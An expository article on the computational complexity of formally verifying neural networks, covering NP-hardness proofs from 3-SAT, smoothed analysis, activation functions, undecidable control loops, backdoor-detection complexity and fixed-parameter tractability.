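# Formal feasibility results for verifying properties of neural networks

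## What does it mean to verify a neural network, and what is a feasibility result?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which training sets by fitting the function to data. Engineers usually judge a trained network by running it on examples not used in training and counting the errors. This testing covers only the inputs they tried. Network verification instead determines, by proof, whether every input in a given set, usually an infinite one, produces an output in an allowed set. Interest in verification grew after researchers found that tiny changes to an image could change the label a classifier gives it, and the field now has its own file format, an annual competition and a body of theorems. A feasibility result is a theorem showing that, under stated assumptions, a particular check can be done within a stated limit on computing resources.

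### Networks and linear regions

Most of the theory concerns feedforward networks built from a single nonlinear function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), short for "rectified linear unit". Each hidden layer of such a network multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and replaces every negative result by zero. For a network with ℓ layers, input x and output f(x):

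h₀ = x

hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, ℓ − 1

f(x) = Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ

The last layer applies no ReLU, following the convention in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026). The input dimension d is the number of coordinates of x, the depth is ℓ, the width n is the number of neurons in the largest hidden layer, and the size is the total number of hidden neurons. Authors count layers differently, so a two-layer network in this convention is a "one-hidden-layer" network in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026).

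A very small network will serve as the running example:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The network has one input, two layers and two hidden neurons, so d = 1, ℓ = 2, and the width and the size are both 2. The weights into the hidden layer are 1 and −1, the weights out of it are both 1, and every bias is zero. At x = 0.4 the neurons output 0.4 and 0, and at x = −0.4 they output 0 and 0.4. The network computes the absolute value of x. Although this network is small, Soltanalian notes that adding up copies of its pair of neurons, one for each link in a large graph, gives networks that are hard to verify.

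A neuron is active at an input if the number entering its ReLU is positive, and inactive otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are active, every "max" disappears from the formula, leaving a linear expression (strictly an affine one, since it may include a constant). A linear region is a set of inputs on which one such expression holds. Two neurons allow four on/off patterns, but x and −x are never both positive, and x = 0 is the only point where neither is positive. So the example has two regions: x ≥ 0, where f(x) = x, and x ≤ 0, where f(x) = −x.

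### Specifications and verifiers

Verifying a network requires a specification, which is a formal statement of the property the network should have. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the inputs and one on the outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a set of inputs X and a set of outputs Y, and writes the claim as "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y". In the example, X is the interval [−1, 1] and Y contains every number up to 1.5, so the specification is f(x) ≤ 1.5 for all x from −1 to 1.

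A common specification for real classifiers is local robustness. For an image x₀ that the network labels correctly, X contains every image within some distance ε of x₀, and Y contains every output that scores the right label above all the others. A proof covers only x₀ and the images within ε of it, so robustness at another image needs a separate proof.

A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. A network is unsafe for a specification if it has a counterexample, and safe otherwise. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe network. It is complete if it always returns the right answer and never "unknown". Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, a false alarm, which is a result of "unsafe" for a safe network, therefore violates completeness but not soundness.

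Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Testing is not sound, because a program that tries a million inputs and returns "safe" when it finds no violation will be wrong about some network. Many fast verifiers stay sound by overestimating the range of possible outputs. In the example, the crudest of them bounds each neuron separately by 1, adds the bounds to get 2, and must return "unknown" because 2 exceeds 1.5.

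Much of the literature instead asks whether some permitted input violates the property. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, ask whether some permitted input reaches a given set of outputs. If that set consists of the forbidden outputs, a "yes" means the network is unsafe. Similarly, a file in VNN-LIB, the format used in the annual competition, lists conditions, and the solver looks for an input that meets them all. For the example, the conditions would be −1 ≤ x, x ≤ 1 and f(x) > 1.5, and an answer of "unsatisfiable" would mean that the property holds.

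Many verifiers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a proof about the real-valued function may therefore not hold for the deployed network. This new version of the VNN-LIB format still permits real-number analysis, but only when the person writing a query explicitly opts in. The complexity theorems of Froese, Sälzer and their co-authors concern the real-valued function, with rational weights.

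### An exact check of the example

We can settle the example exactly by solving each region separately. On [0, 1] the network computes x, whose largest value is 1, at x = 1. On [−1, 0] it computes −x, whose largest value is also 1, at x = −1. The maximum over the whole interval is therefore 1, and since 1 ≤ 1.5, the network is safe. If the specification had been f(x) ≤ 0.9, the same calculation would have given the counterexample x = 1.

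The method works for any ReLU network, provided linear inequalities describe X and Y. Finding the worst output on each region is then a linear program, which means maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Fast algorithms exist for such problems. Froese and colleagues analyse the general procedure, using an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer, solves one linear program for each region and each output constraint, and compares every maximum with its limit. The answer is always right, but a larger network can have an enormous number of regions to check.

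### Polynomial time, NP and coNP

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of length N, it takes at most a number of steps given by some fixed polynomial, such as N² or N³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve; Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, gives the formal definition. For verification, N is the number of bits needed to write down the network and the specification. Polynomial time corresponds only roughly to "practical", because an algorithm that takes N⁵⁰ steps also runs in polynomial time.

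NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

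For a problem in coNP, every "no" answer has a short certificate. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge call these certificates of disqualification, in contrast to the certificates of membership used for NP. The question "is this network free of any such group of 300 friends?" is in coNP because a single such group proves that the answer is "no".

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause of a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers show how to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. Such a proof rules out a polynomial-time method only if P and NP differ.

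Whether P ≠ NP was still an open question in December 2026, and according to *Computational Complexity*, a proof is unlikely soon, by human or machine. But an algebraic analogue, Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, has been proved. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Theorists had regarded the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

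### Why "unsafe" is easier to prove than "safe"

If a network is unsafe, anyone with one bad input can prove it by running that input through the network and looking at the output. But an input is a list of real numbers, and Sälzer and Lange found that an earlier, widely cited argument did not show that a bad input could be written down in a reasonable number of digits.

Their repair changes the certificate. It records, for each ReLU, whether the neuron is active or inactive. With that pattern fixed the whole question collapses into one linear program, which the checker solves in polynomial time. (This also disposes of the worry about digits, because a solvable linear program with fractional coefficients always has a solution of modest length.)

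"Safe" is a claim about every input in X, so checking a single input cannot prove it. The example still has a short proof. Suppose some input gave an output above 1.5. If x ≥ 0, the output is x, so x > 1.5, which contradicts x ≤ 1. If x ≤ 0, the output is −x, so x < −1.5, which contradicts x ≥ −1.

Some working verifiers produce proofs of the same shape. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree in which each branching splits the problem into two cases, one where a particular neuron is active and one where it is inactive. Each leaf contains a list of multipliers that combine the linear constraints into an evident contradiction, like "1.5 < x ≤ 1" in the example. A verifier can often deduce that a neuron is always active or always inactive, so it doesn't need to split on that neuron. Otherwise, each split may double the number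 of cases, and the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Isac and colleagues cut the size of these proofs by 37 to 82 per cent on average by removing unnecessary steps, but the worst case is still exponential.

It seems unlikely that every safe network has a short, quickly checkable proof of safety, whatever style of proof is used. Exact verification is NP-hard, so if every safe network had such a proof, NP would equal coNP. The two classes would be equal if P equalled NP. Otherwise nobody knows whether they are, though most complexity theorists expect them to differ. Many individual networks do have short safety proofs, and one aim of feasibility research is to find whole classes of networks that do.

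### Worst case and average case

A worst-case guarantee holds for every network in a class, while an average-case guarantee holds for typical networks drawn from a stated probability distribution and may fail on the rest.

A worst-case hardness theorem rules out a fast algorithm that works on every network in the class, but not one that works on nearly all the networks people actually train. Similarly, *Computational Complexity* points out that P ≠ NP could be true even if existing solvers work well on the problems that matter.

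An average-case theorem is only as relevant as the distribution it assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* record the common observation that worst-case complexity is often the more reliable measure of difficulty unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. Such assumptions are hard to make for neural networks, because nobody has a simple description of the distribution of networks that training produces. Random weights are easy to analyse but do not represent trained ones.

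Soltanalian studies smoothed analysis, a compromise between worst-case and average-case analysis. An adversary picks the network, random noise shifts every weight and bias slightly, and the running time is averaged over the noise alone. A hardness theorem in this setting is stronger than a worst-case one because it shows that the difficulty does not depend on precisely chosen weights. It still does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, as Soltanalian states explicitly.

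Averaging over networks differs from averaging over inputs. If x is uniformly random on [−1, 1], the example network's average output is 0.5, while its maximum is 1. A theorem about computing such an average may hold for every network in a class, which would make it a worst-case guarantee over networks about an average over inputs.

### The four parts of a feasibility result

A feasibility result specifies a class of networks, a property to check or estimate, the kind of guarantee, and the computational resources required. The guarantee may be exact, one-sided (sound, but allowing the answer "unknown"), or subject to a small probability of error. It may hold for all networks in the class or only for typical ones. Hardness theorems have the same four parts, but they give a lower bound on the resources required. The following sections describe each theorem in these terms because a result that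 is strong in one part is often weaker in another.

The region-by-region check of Froese and colleagues gives one example of a feasibility result. It applies to all ReLU networks with ℓ layers, width n and d inputs, and can verify any specification that uses linear inequalities to define the permitted inputs and outputs. The guarantee is exact and holds in the worst case. The running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) multiplied by a polynomial in N, the total number of bits in the network and specification.

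Three of those parts are about as favorable as one could ask for, but they come at the expense of the fourth. The factor n^((ℓ−1)d) equals 2 for the example network, one for each region, but it is 10³⁰ for a network with ten inputs and a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons.

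## Why is exact verification hard in general?

The figure of 10³⁰ is for one particular algorithm, and other algorithms do far better on many networks. But exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm is fast on all of them. The problem remains NP-hard even for very simple kinds of network, and adding random noise to the weights does not remove the difficulty. Feedback loops and some other activation functions make the problem even harder.

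### The original proof and its repair

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) gave the first proof that verifying neural networks is NP-hard. It also stated that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. Strictly, this applies to the question of whether some permitted input gives a forbidden output. The opposite question, whether all permitted inputs give allowed outputs, is coNP-complete, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains. An algorithm that answers either question also answers the other.

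The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network, with an input of 1 standing for "true" and 0 for "false". But the inputs are real numbers, so something has to exclude values such as 0.3. Katz and colleagues attached to each input x a small subnetwork that computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

for some small ε. They claimed that for x between 0 and 1 the result is at most ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that the result is 0 at x = 2ε, and that in fact every x from 0 to 1 passes the test. Their replacement is

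ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues later fixed this step in a slightly different way, but their extended paper still contained the other gap, about how many digits a bad input might need. Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the theorem itself, only its proof.

Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for very simple networks. It is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It is also NP-hard when weights and biases can take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero, whatever the two nonzero values are, and when every ReLU reads just one number from the previous layer. They concluded that useful classes of network with a polynomial-time check are unlikely to exist, but they extrapolated this from their theorems and did not prove it.

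The hardness depends on the ReLUs. If every neuron outputs its weighted sum unchanged, the network computes one affine function, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that the standard verification questions can then be answered in polynomial time.

### 3-SAT with four ReLUs per clause

Soltanalian's translation from 3-SAT is simple enough to give in full. It starts with a formula that has n variables and m clauses. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable Xᵢ or its negation. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable Xᵢ. A literal's value v is xᵢ if the literal is Xᵢ, and 1 − xᵢ if it is "not Xᵢ".

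Each clause gets four ReLUs, all in the same hidden layer:

- for each of its three literals, a neuron ReLU(v − ½), with output weight 2/3;
- one "overflow" neuron ReLU(L − ⅓), where L is the average of the three literal values, with output weight −1.

The output g(x) is the sum of all these contributions.

Suppose first that every input is exactly 0 or 1. A true literal contributes 2/3 × ½ = ⅓, and a false one contributes nothing. If k ≥ 1 literals in a clause are true, they contribute k/3 and the overflow neuron subtracts (k − 1)/3, so the clause contributes ⅓. If none is true, the clause contributes 0. An assignment that makes u of the m clauses false therefore gives g = (m − u)/3.

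Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 might conceivably do better, and the heart of the proof is that they can't. Let δ be the distance from a literal's value v to the nearer of 0 and 1. A little algebra shows that the literal's neuron contributes (v − δ)/3. Adding up the three literals and subtracting the overflow term, we find that a clause contributes

min(L, ⅓) − D/3

where D is the sum of its three δ's. Now round every input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer (and ½ to 1). If the rounded assignment makes the clause true, the clause is now worth ⅓, and it cannot have been worth more before. If the rounded assignment makes the clause false, then v = δ for each of its literals, so L = D/3 and the clause was worth at most 0 before rounding. It is worth exactly 0 afterwards. Rounding never lowers the output, so some corner of the box gives the maximum:

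max g = (m − u*)/3

Here u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment makes false. Soltanalian also checked the identity on 18 random formulas with a general-purpose optimiser, and the two answers agreed to within 10⁻¹⁴.

For example, suppose a formula has three variables and consists of all eight clauses that contain each variable once, plain or negated. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false. If all three variables are false, for instance, the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" fails and the other seven hold. So m = 8, u* = 1, and the maximum is 7/3, which the network reaches at every corner of the cube. At the centre, where every input is ½, the output is −4/3.

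Suppose we replace "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" with a second copy of one of the other clauses. Setting all three variables to false now makes all eight clauses true, so u* = 0 and the maximum rises to 8/3. Both networks have 32 ReLUs and differ in a single clause, but only the one with all eight sign patterns is safe for the specification g(x) ≤ 5/2.

The same construction works for any formula. The network has only 4m ReLUs, and the verifier checks whether g(x) ≤ m/3 − 1/6 over the whole box. It returns "unsafe" exactly when some assignment makes every clause true. A polynomial-time exact verifier would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, and hence for every problem in NP. Trying every corner of the box is easy with three variables, which give eight corners, but impractical with 300, which give 2³⁰⁰.

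### Does random noise on the weights help?

This construction depends on neat values such as 2/3 and 1/2, which training does not produce, so the hard networks might be rare exceptions that a little noise would eliminate. Smoothed analysis can test this by averaging the running time over random noise added to a network chosen by an adversary. Spielman and Teng introduced the method to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice. Here the noise is Gaussian and independent for each weight and bias, the noise level is its standard deviation, and the verifier must still be exactly right about the noisy network.

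Noise can easily invalidate an ordinary hardness proof. A single false clause changes the maximum of g by ⅓, however long the formula is. A formula with a million clauses gives four million noisy neurons, and their combined noise could hide that change.

Soltanalian avoids this problem by using Håstad's 2001 theorem. It is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas that some assignment makes true from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second, so a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side. At a noise level of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), the average shift in the output is at most about 0.009m. Both the margin and the noise grow in proportion to m, so the margin stays larger than the average shift as m increases, and the chance that noise changes the correct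 answer is at most e^(−m/8).

A verifier with polynomial average running time on such noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. The algorithm would translate the formula into a network, add the noise, run the verifier with a time limit, and use the result to answer the 3-SAT question. NP would then be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Complexity theorists generally don't expect this. So, unless NP is contained in BPP, no exact verifier has polynomial average running time over the noise for every base network. This holds even if the network has one hidden layer, every hidden neuron has at most three inputs, and all the original weights and biases lie between −1 and 1.

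Simulations with the two eight-clause networks illustrate the effect. At a noise level of 0.042, far above the one in the theorem, the answer stayed correct about 70 per cent of the time with a single block and 99 per cent of the time with 128 blocks joined together. But when only one of the 128 blocks had the defect, the noise level at which Soltanalian's bound could still guarantee the answer fell by a factor of more than a hundred. At a higher noise level of 0.063, the noise pushed the maxima systematically to one side, and joining more blocks no longer made the answer reliable.

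If trained networks are easier to verify than the worst case, the theorem implies that the reason must be more specific than the absence of exact coincidences among their weights, which is a popular sort of explanation. The theorem does not predict how long a verifier will take on a network trained on real data. It also leaves open the possibility of fast algorithms for networks with few inputs, for special architectures, or for networks whose training has left wide safety margins.

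### How the activation function changes the problem

ReLU networks are a fairly benign case, because once you fix which neurons are active, the remaining problem is a linear program. The same approach works for any piecewise linear activation. *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023) proves that deciding whether a bad input exists is NP-complete for every piecewise linear activation with rational coefficients, except linear ones.

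Curved activations are another story. Suppose a neuron outputs the square of the number it receives, and we ask whether some input gives an output of exactly 2. The only such inputs are √2 and −√2, and neither has a finite decimal or fractional form. Squaring neurons can also multiply, because

xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]

so a network of them can represent any system of polynomial equations. Deciding whether such a system, possibly with inequalities as well, has a solution in real numbers is the existential theory of the reals. Complexity theorists write ∃ℝ for the class of problems that translate into it. This class contains NP, and Wurm describes the gap between the two as presumably large.

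Wurm showed that verification is ∃ℝ-complete for every non-linear polynomial activation, and at least as hard as ∃ℝ for the exponential function and various S-shaped functions. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) lists the arctangent, the Gaussian and ELU, a curved variant of ReLU, among the activations for which verification is at least this hard.

For networks with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), it is unclear whether an exact verification algorithm exists. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and "less than" are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine in finite time whether any such statement is true. He then asked whether this still holds when the statements can also include the exponential function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* still described the answer as unknown in April 2026. *On the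 Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) recounts that Macintyre and Wilkie proved in the 1990s that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, tied verification to this question in both directions. One direction is straightforward. The statement y = sigmoid(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)y = eˣ, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify sigmoid networks. For the converse they had to build logarithms out of activation functions, which they did with the identity

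sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x, for 0 < x < 1

Logarithms then give multiplication, because ln a + ln b = ln ab, and enough of the exponential function to encode Tarski's problem. However, the proof needs the term ln(1 + x), which comes from NLReLU, an activation that few people use. For networks with only the usual activations, a positive answer to Tarski's question would provide an exact verifier, but a negative answer might not rule one out. *Verisig* (2018) proves that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights.

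In practice, allowing a small error removes much of this difficulty. Isac and colleagues report that if the verifier may misjudge networks whose worst output is within ε of the limit, the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid as well as ReLU networks. The open question is therefore about borderline cases, where the output comes arbitrarily close to the limit and the verifier must still decide which side it falls on.

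### Networks in a loop

The problems so far involve a single run of the network, but a network used as a controller runs repeatedly. At each step, it reads the state of a physical system, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car in front, and outputs a command. The physical system, called the plant, then moves to a new state. Verifying safety now means determining whether the system can reach a bad state after any number of steps.

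*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that the reachability problem is undecidable for control systems whose controller is a ReLU network. This means no algorithm can always correctly determine whether such a system can reach a given set of states. The proof uses two-counter machines, which store two whole numbers and follow a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it unless it is already zero, or jumps to another line if it is zero. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it eventually stops.

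A ReLU network can carry out one step of the machine. It has three inputs, for the current line number p and the two counters, and three outputs for their new values. For each line ℓ, a small subnetwork outputs 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. On whole numbers, one formula that does this is

ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − ℓ) + ReLU(p − ℓ − 1)

This signal switches on only the instruction for line ℓ. If c is a counter and s is the signal, then c + s adds 1 when the instruction is on, and ReLU(c − s) subtracts 1. The plant only feeds the outputs back as the next inputs. If the "bad states" are those whose line number is that of the stop instruction, the system reaches a bad state exactly when the machine stops.

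Six hidden layers and whole-number weights are enough for this, with a single known starting state. One hidden layer is also enough if the number of inputs can grow with the machine's program. *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves a related result, that a width of 4 is enough for Turing completeness when a network runs in a loop. Turing completeness is the ability to carry out any computation that a computer can.

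Schilling and Zimmermann also show that for a broad class of plants, including models of adaptive cruise control, searching through increasing numbers of steps will find a bad state if one is reachable. But if the system is safe, the search may never end. The problem is decidable if the number of steps is fixed and the plant is piecewise linear, because we can then chain copies of the network and plant into one large network that runs once. The proof of undecidability also needs exact counters that can grow without limit, so it doesn't cover systems that run entirely in floating-point arithmetic. These have finitely many states, which a computer could in principle check, though there would usually be far too many.

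### Questions with more than one quantifier

Ordinary verification checks whether a property holds for every input x, and the property fails if there is an x that violates it. Some security questions combine "for every" and "there is". For example, an attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, so that the network behaves normally until an image contains a certain small patch, the trigger, and then always outputs the attacker's target class. Checking for such a backdoor means deciding whether there is a trigger such that, for every image containing it, the network outputs the target class.

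The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". NP and coNP form its first level, and "there is … for every …" questions belong to a class on the second level, written Σ₂ᴾ. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) points out that a linear arithmetic formula can describe everything a ReLU network computes, and that the formula's length grows only in proportion to the network's size. It then follows from a theorem Sontag proved in 1985 that each such question about a ReLU network is on the level its quantifiers suggest, or lower. The table gives some results for ReLU networks.

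| Question | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does some permitted input give a forbidden output? | there is an input | NP-complete |
| Does a risk score never fall when a given risk factor rises? | for every pair of inputs | coNP-complete |
| Does some trigger, with pixel values from a finite list, force the target class? | there is a trigger, for every input | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Can a small change to any input alter its class? | for every input, there is a change | second level; hardness open |
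| Can errors in the stored weights lead to a forbidden output? | there are weights and an input | ∃ℝ-complete |

The hardness proof for backdoors again uses a network that counts true clauses. The patch sets some of the variables, the rest of the image sets the others, and the network outputs the target class if at least one clause is false. A trigger therefore exists exactly when some setting of the patch variables makes the formula false for every setting of the others. This hardness implies that no complete backdoor detector can work by making polynomially many calls to an ordinary robustness verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a low level, which most theorists think unlikely. Like NP-hardness, this result concerns the worst case.

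Wurm's proof depends on pixel values coming from a finite list. In Soltanalian's network, an input of ½ never helps the adversary, who wants as many true clauses as possible. Someone looking for a trigger wants a false clause, and in Wurm's network an input of ½ makes a variable and its negation both count as false. The clause "u or not u" is true for either truth value of u, but an input of ½ makes it false. The proof therefore fails for triggers with arbitrary real values, and nobody knows whether that version of the problem is equally hard. Wurm suggests that this might be why detectors that search over continuous values sometimes find "triggers" that nobody planted.

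In the last row of the table, the weights themselves are unknown. An attacker might have flipped bits in memory, or analog hardware might store each weight only approximately. An unknown weight multiplies an unknown neuron value, so the constraints are no longer linear. Wurm proved that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks with no activation function, for which ordinary verification takes polynomial time. It remains ∃ℝ-complete when the permitted errors shrink as the network grows. Many exact verifiers encode a ReLU network as linear constraints plus yes-or-no variables, and no polynomial-size encoding of that kind can handle uncertain weights unless ∃ℝ = NP. The proof requires some stored weights to appear in two places in the network, as they do in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every part of an image. Whether the problem is equally hard when each weight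 appears only once is still open.

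## Which limits on a network's size or shape make exact verification tractable?

The hardness proof from 3-SAT gives the network one input for each variable in the formula, so it needs networks whose input dimension can grow without limit. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed and only the width grows, exact verification takes polynomial time. But the exponent depends on both fixed numbers and soon becomes too large for the algorithm to be useful. Theorists have mostly ruled out a better algorithm that avoids this, but their conclusion rests on several assumptions, one of which was found to be false in October 2026.

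### Counting linear regions

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane, which is a point for one input, a line for two and a plane for three. Together the hyperplanes cut the input space into linear regions. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, but most never occur.

For two inputs, we can count the regions by drawing the lines one at a time. The j-th line crosses the earlier ones in at most j − 1 points. These points divide it into at most j pieces, and each piece cuts one existing region in two. So n lines create at most

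1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

regions. For 100 neurons this is 5,051, compared with about 10³⁰ patterns. The same argument in d dimensions gives a maximum of

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons. With 100 neurons and ten inputs the maximum is about 1.9 × 10¹³. A computer that solved a million linear programs per second would finish the two-input network in about five milliseconds and the ten-input network in about seven months. With 20 inputs it would need more than 20 million years.

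Additional layers multiply the number of regions. Inside one region of the first hidden layer, the second layer's inputs are affine functions of x, so its neurons also switch along hyperplanes. With two inputs and 100 neurons per layer, these hyperplanes cut the region into at most 5,051 pieces, and three such layers allow up to 5,051³ regions, or about 1.3 × 10¹¹. In general, each hidden layer contributes a factor of roughly n^d, which is the source of the running time n^((ℓ−1)d) of Froese and colleagues.

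Deep networks can really have this many regions, even with a single input. Take the two-neuron layer

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

On [0, 1], the graph of T is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying T twice gives two tents, applying it three times gives four, and after t layers the graph has 2ᵗ straight pieces. Fifty layers with 100 neurons in total therefore give about 10¹⁵ pieces, whereas a single hidden layer of 100 neurons gives at most 101.

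### Two-level lattice networks

Ferlez and Shoukry, in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, proved that for a fixed number of inputs, verification is polynomial in the number of neurons for two kinds of network. One is the network with a single hidden layer. The other is the two-level lattice network, which has more layers but a very regular structure. It computes

f(x) = max over j of ( min over i in Sⱼ of Lᵢ(x) )

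where L₁, …, L_N are affine functions and S₁, …, S_M are lists of which functions to compare. The running example fits this form, because |x| = max(x, −x).

The ranking of the N functions' values at x determines which function the network outputs. This ranking can change only where two functions are equal, and each pair is equal on a hyperplane. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 functions give 190 hyperplanes, which divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 18,146 regions. The verifier solves one linear program per region and output constraint, as before. The running time is polynomial in N and M but still exponential in the number of inputs.

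Any function that a ReLU network computes can take this form, but converting a deep network to a lattice before verifying it can be impractical. The lattice needs a separate Lᵢ for every distinct affine formula in the original, which means about 10¹⁵ of them for the fifty-layer tent network. Ferlez and Shoukry say that their theorem relates verification time to the size of the lattice, not to how complicated a function it computes. Lattices don't always compare badly, though, because a lattice stores each formula only once, however many separate regions use it.

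Some networks have very few inputs, particularly in control, where a network may read only a handful of measurements such as speed and distance. Ferlez and Shoukry, who had such controllers in mind, adapted their algorithm to check whether a controlled system that starts in a given set of states remains in that set at the next step. In their experiments, the running time did grow polynomially. An image classifier takes thousands of pixels as inputs, far too many for this method.

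### When few neurons can switch

A specification usually concerns a small set X of permitted inputs, and many neurons may be always active or always inactive on X. A verifier doesn't need to split on a neuron if it can show that the neuron is fixed in this way, as in the proof trees that Isac and colleagues describe. If only k neurons can change state on X, at most 2ᵏ activation patterns are possible, so 2ᵏ linear programs are enough to check each output constraint. This holds for any depth and any number of inputs.

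In the running example, if X is the interval from 0.2 to 1, neither neuron can switch and one linear program is enough. A network of 1,000 neurons, 12 of which can switch, needs at most 4,096 linear programs. With 60 switching neurons, the bound is about 10¹⁸, which is too many to solve. But if the network has one hidden layer and few inputs, the hyperplane count applies to the 60 switching neurons alone. With two inputs, there are at most 1,831 regions.

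Parameterized complexity distinguishes bounds like 2ᵏ from bounds like n^d. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · N^c, where k is the parameter, N is the input size, f is any function of k alone, and c is a constant independent of k. Verification is FPT when the parameter is the number of neurons that can switch. When the parameter is the number of inputs d, region enumeration shows only the weaker property XP, which means that the time is polynomial for each fixed d but the exponent rises with d. For a network with 1,000 neurons in its hidden layer, going from five inputs to six multiplies the work by about 1,000 under an n^d bound. Under a bound such as 2^d · n², the work would only double.

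### A question that is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs

Deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective, meaning that two different inputs never give the same output, is fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension d. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) studies this problem, which matters for networks meant to be run backwards, as in some generative models. By an earlier theorem, a layer is injective exactly when the weight vectors of the active neurons span all d dimensions in every linear region. Checking this region by region takes about m^d steps for m neurons.

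Their algorithm instead searches for a bad region, where the active neurons' weight vectors span fewer than d dimensions, by deciding step by step which neurons are active. At each step it considers the neurons whose weight vectors would add a new dimension. If some input in the remaining search space makes all of them inactive, the algorithm has found a bad region. If not, every remaining input activates at least one of them, and Helly's theorem, a result about convex sets, guarantees that this is still true for some subset of d + 1 of them. The algorithm therefore has to try only d + 1 choices. Each choice adds a dimension, so there are at most d steps, and the search tree has at most about (d + 1)^d nodes.

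For d = 5 inputs and m = 10,000 neurons, m^d is 10²⁰ and (d + 1)^d is 7,776. The number of neurons now affects only the polynomial factor.

If verification had an algorithm like this, large networks with ten or fifteen inputs might be feasible to verify. Whether such an algorithm exists was an open problem at the learning theory conference COLT in 2025.

### Why no such algorithm is likely for verification

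In an ICLR 2026 paper, which they extended that September, Froese and colleagues studied positivity, the problem of deciding whether f(x) > 0 for some input x in d-dimensional space. If no such input exists, the network satisfies the specification f(x) ≤ 0, so positivity is one of the simplest verification problems. They proved that positivity is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to d for networks with ℓ layers.

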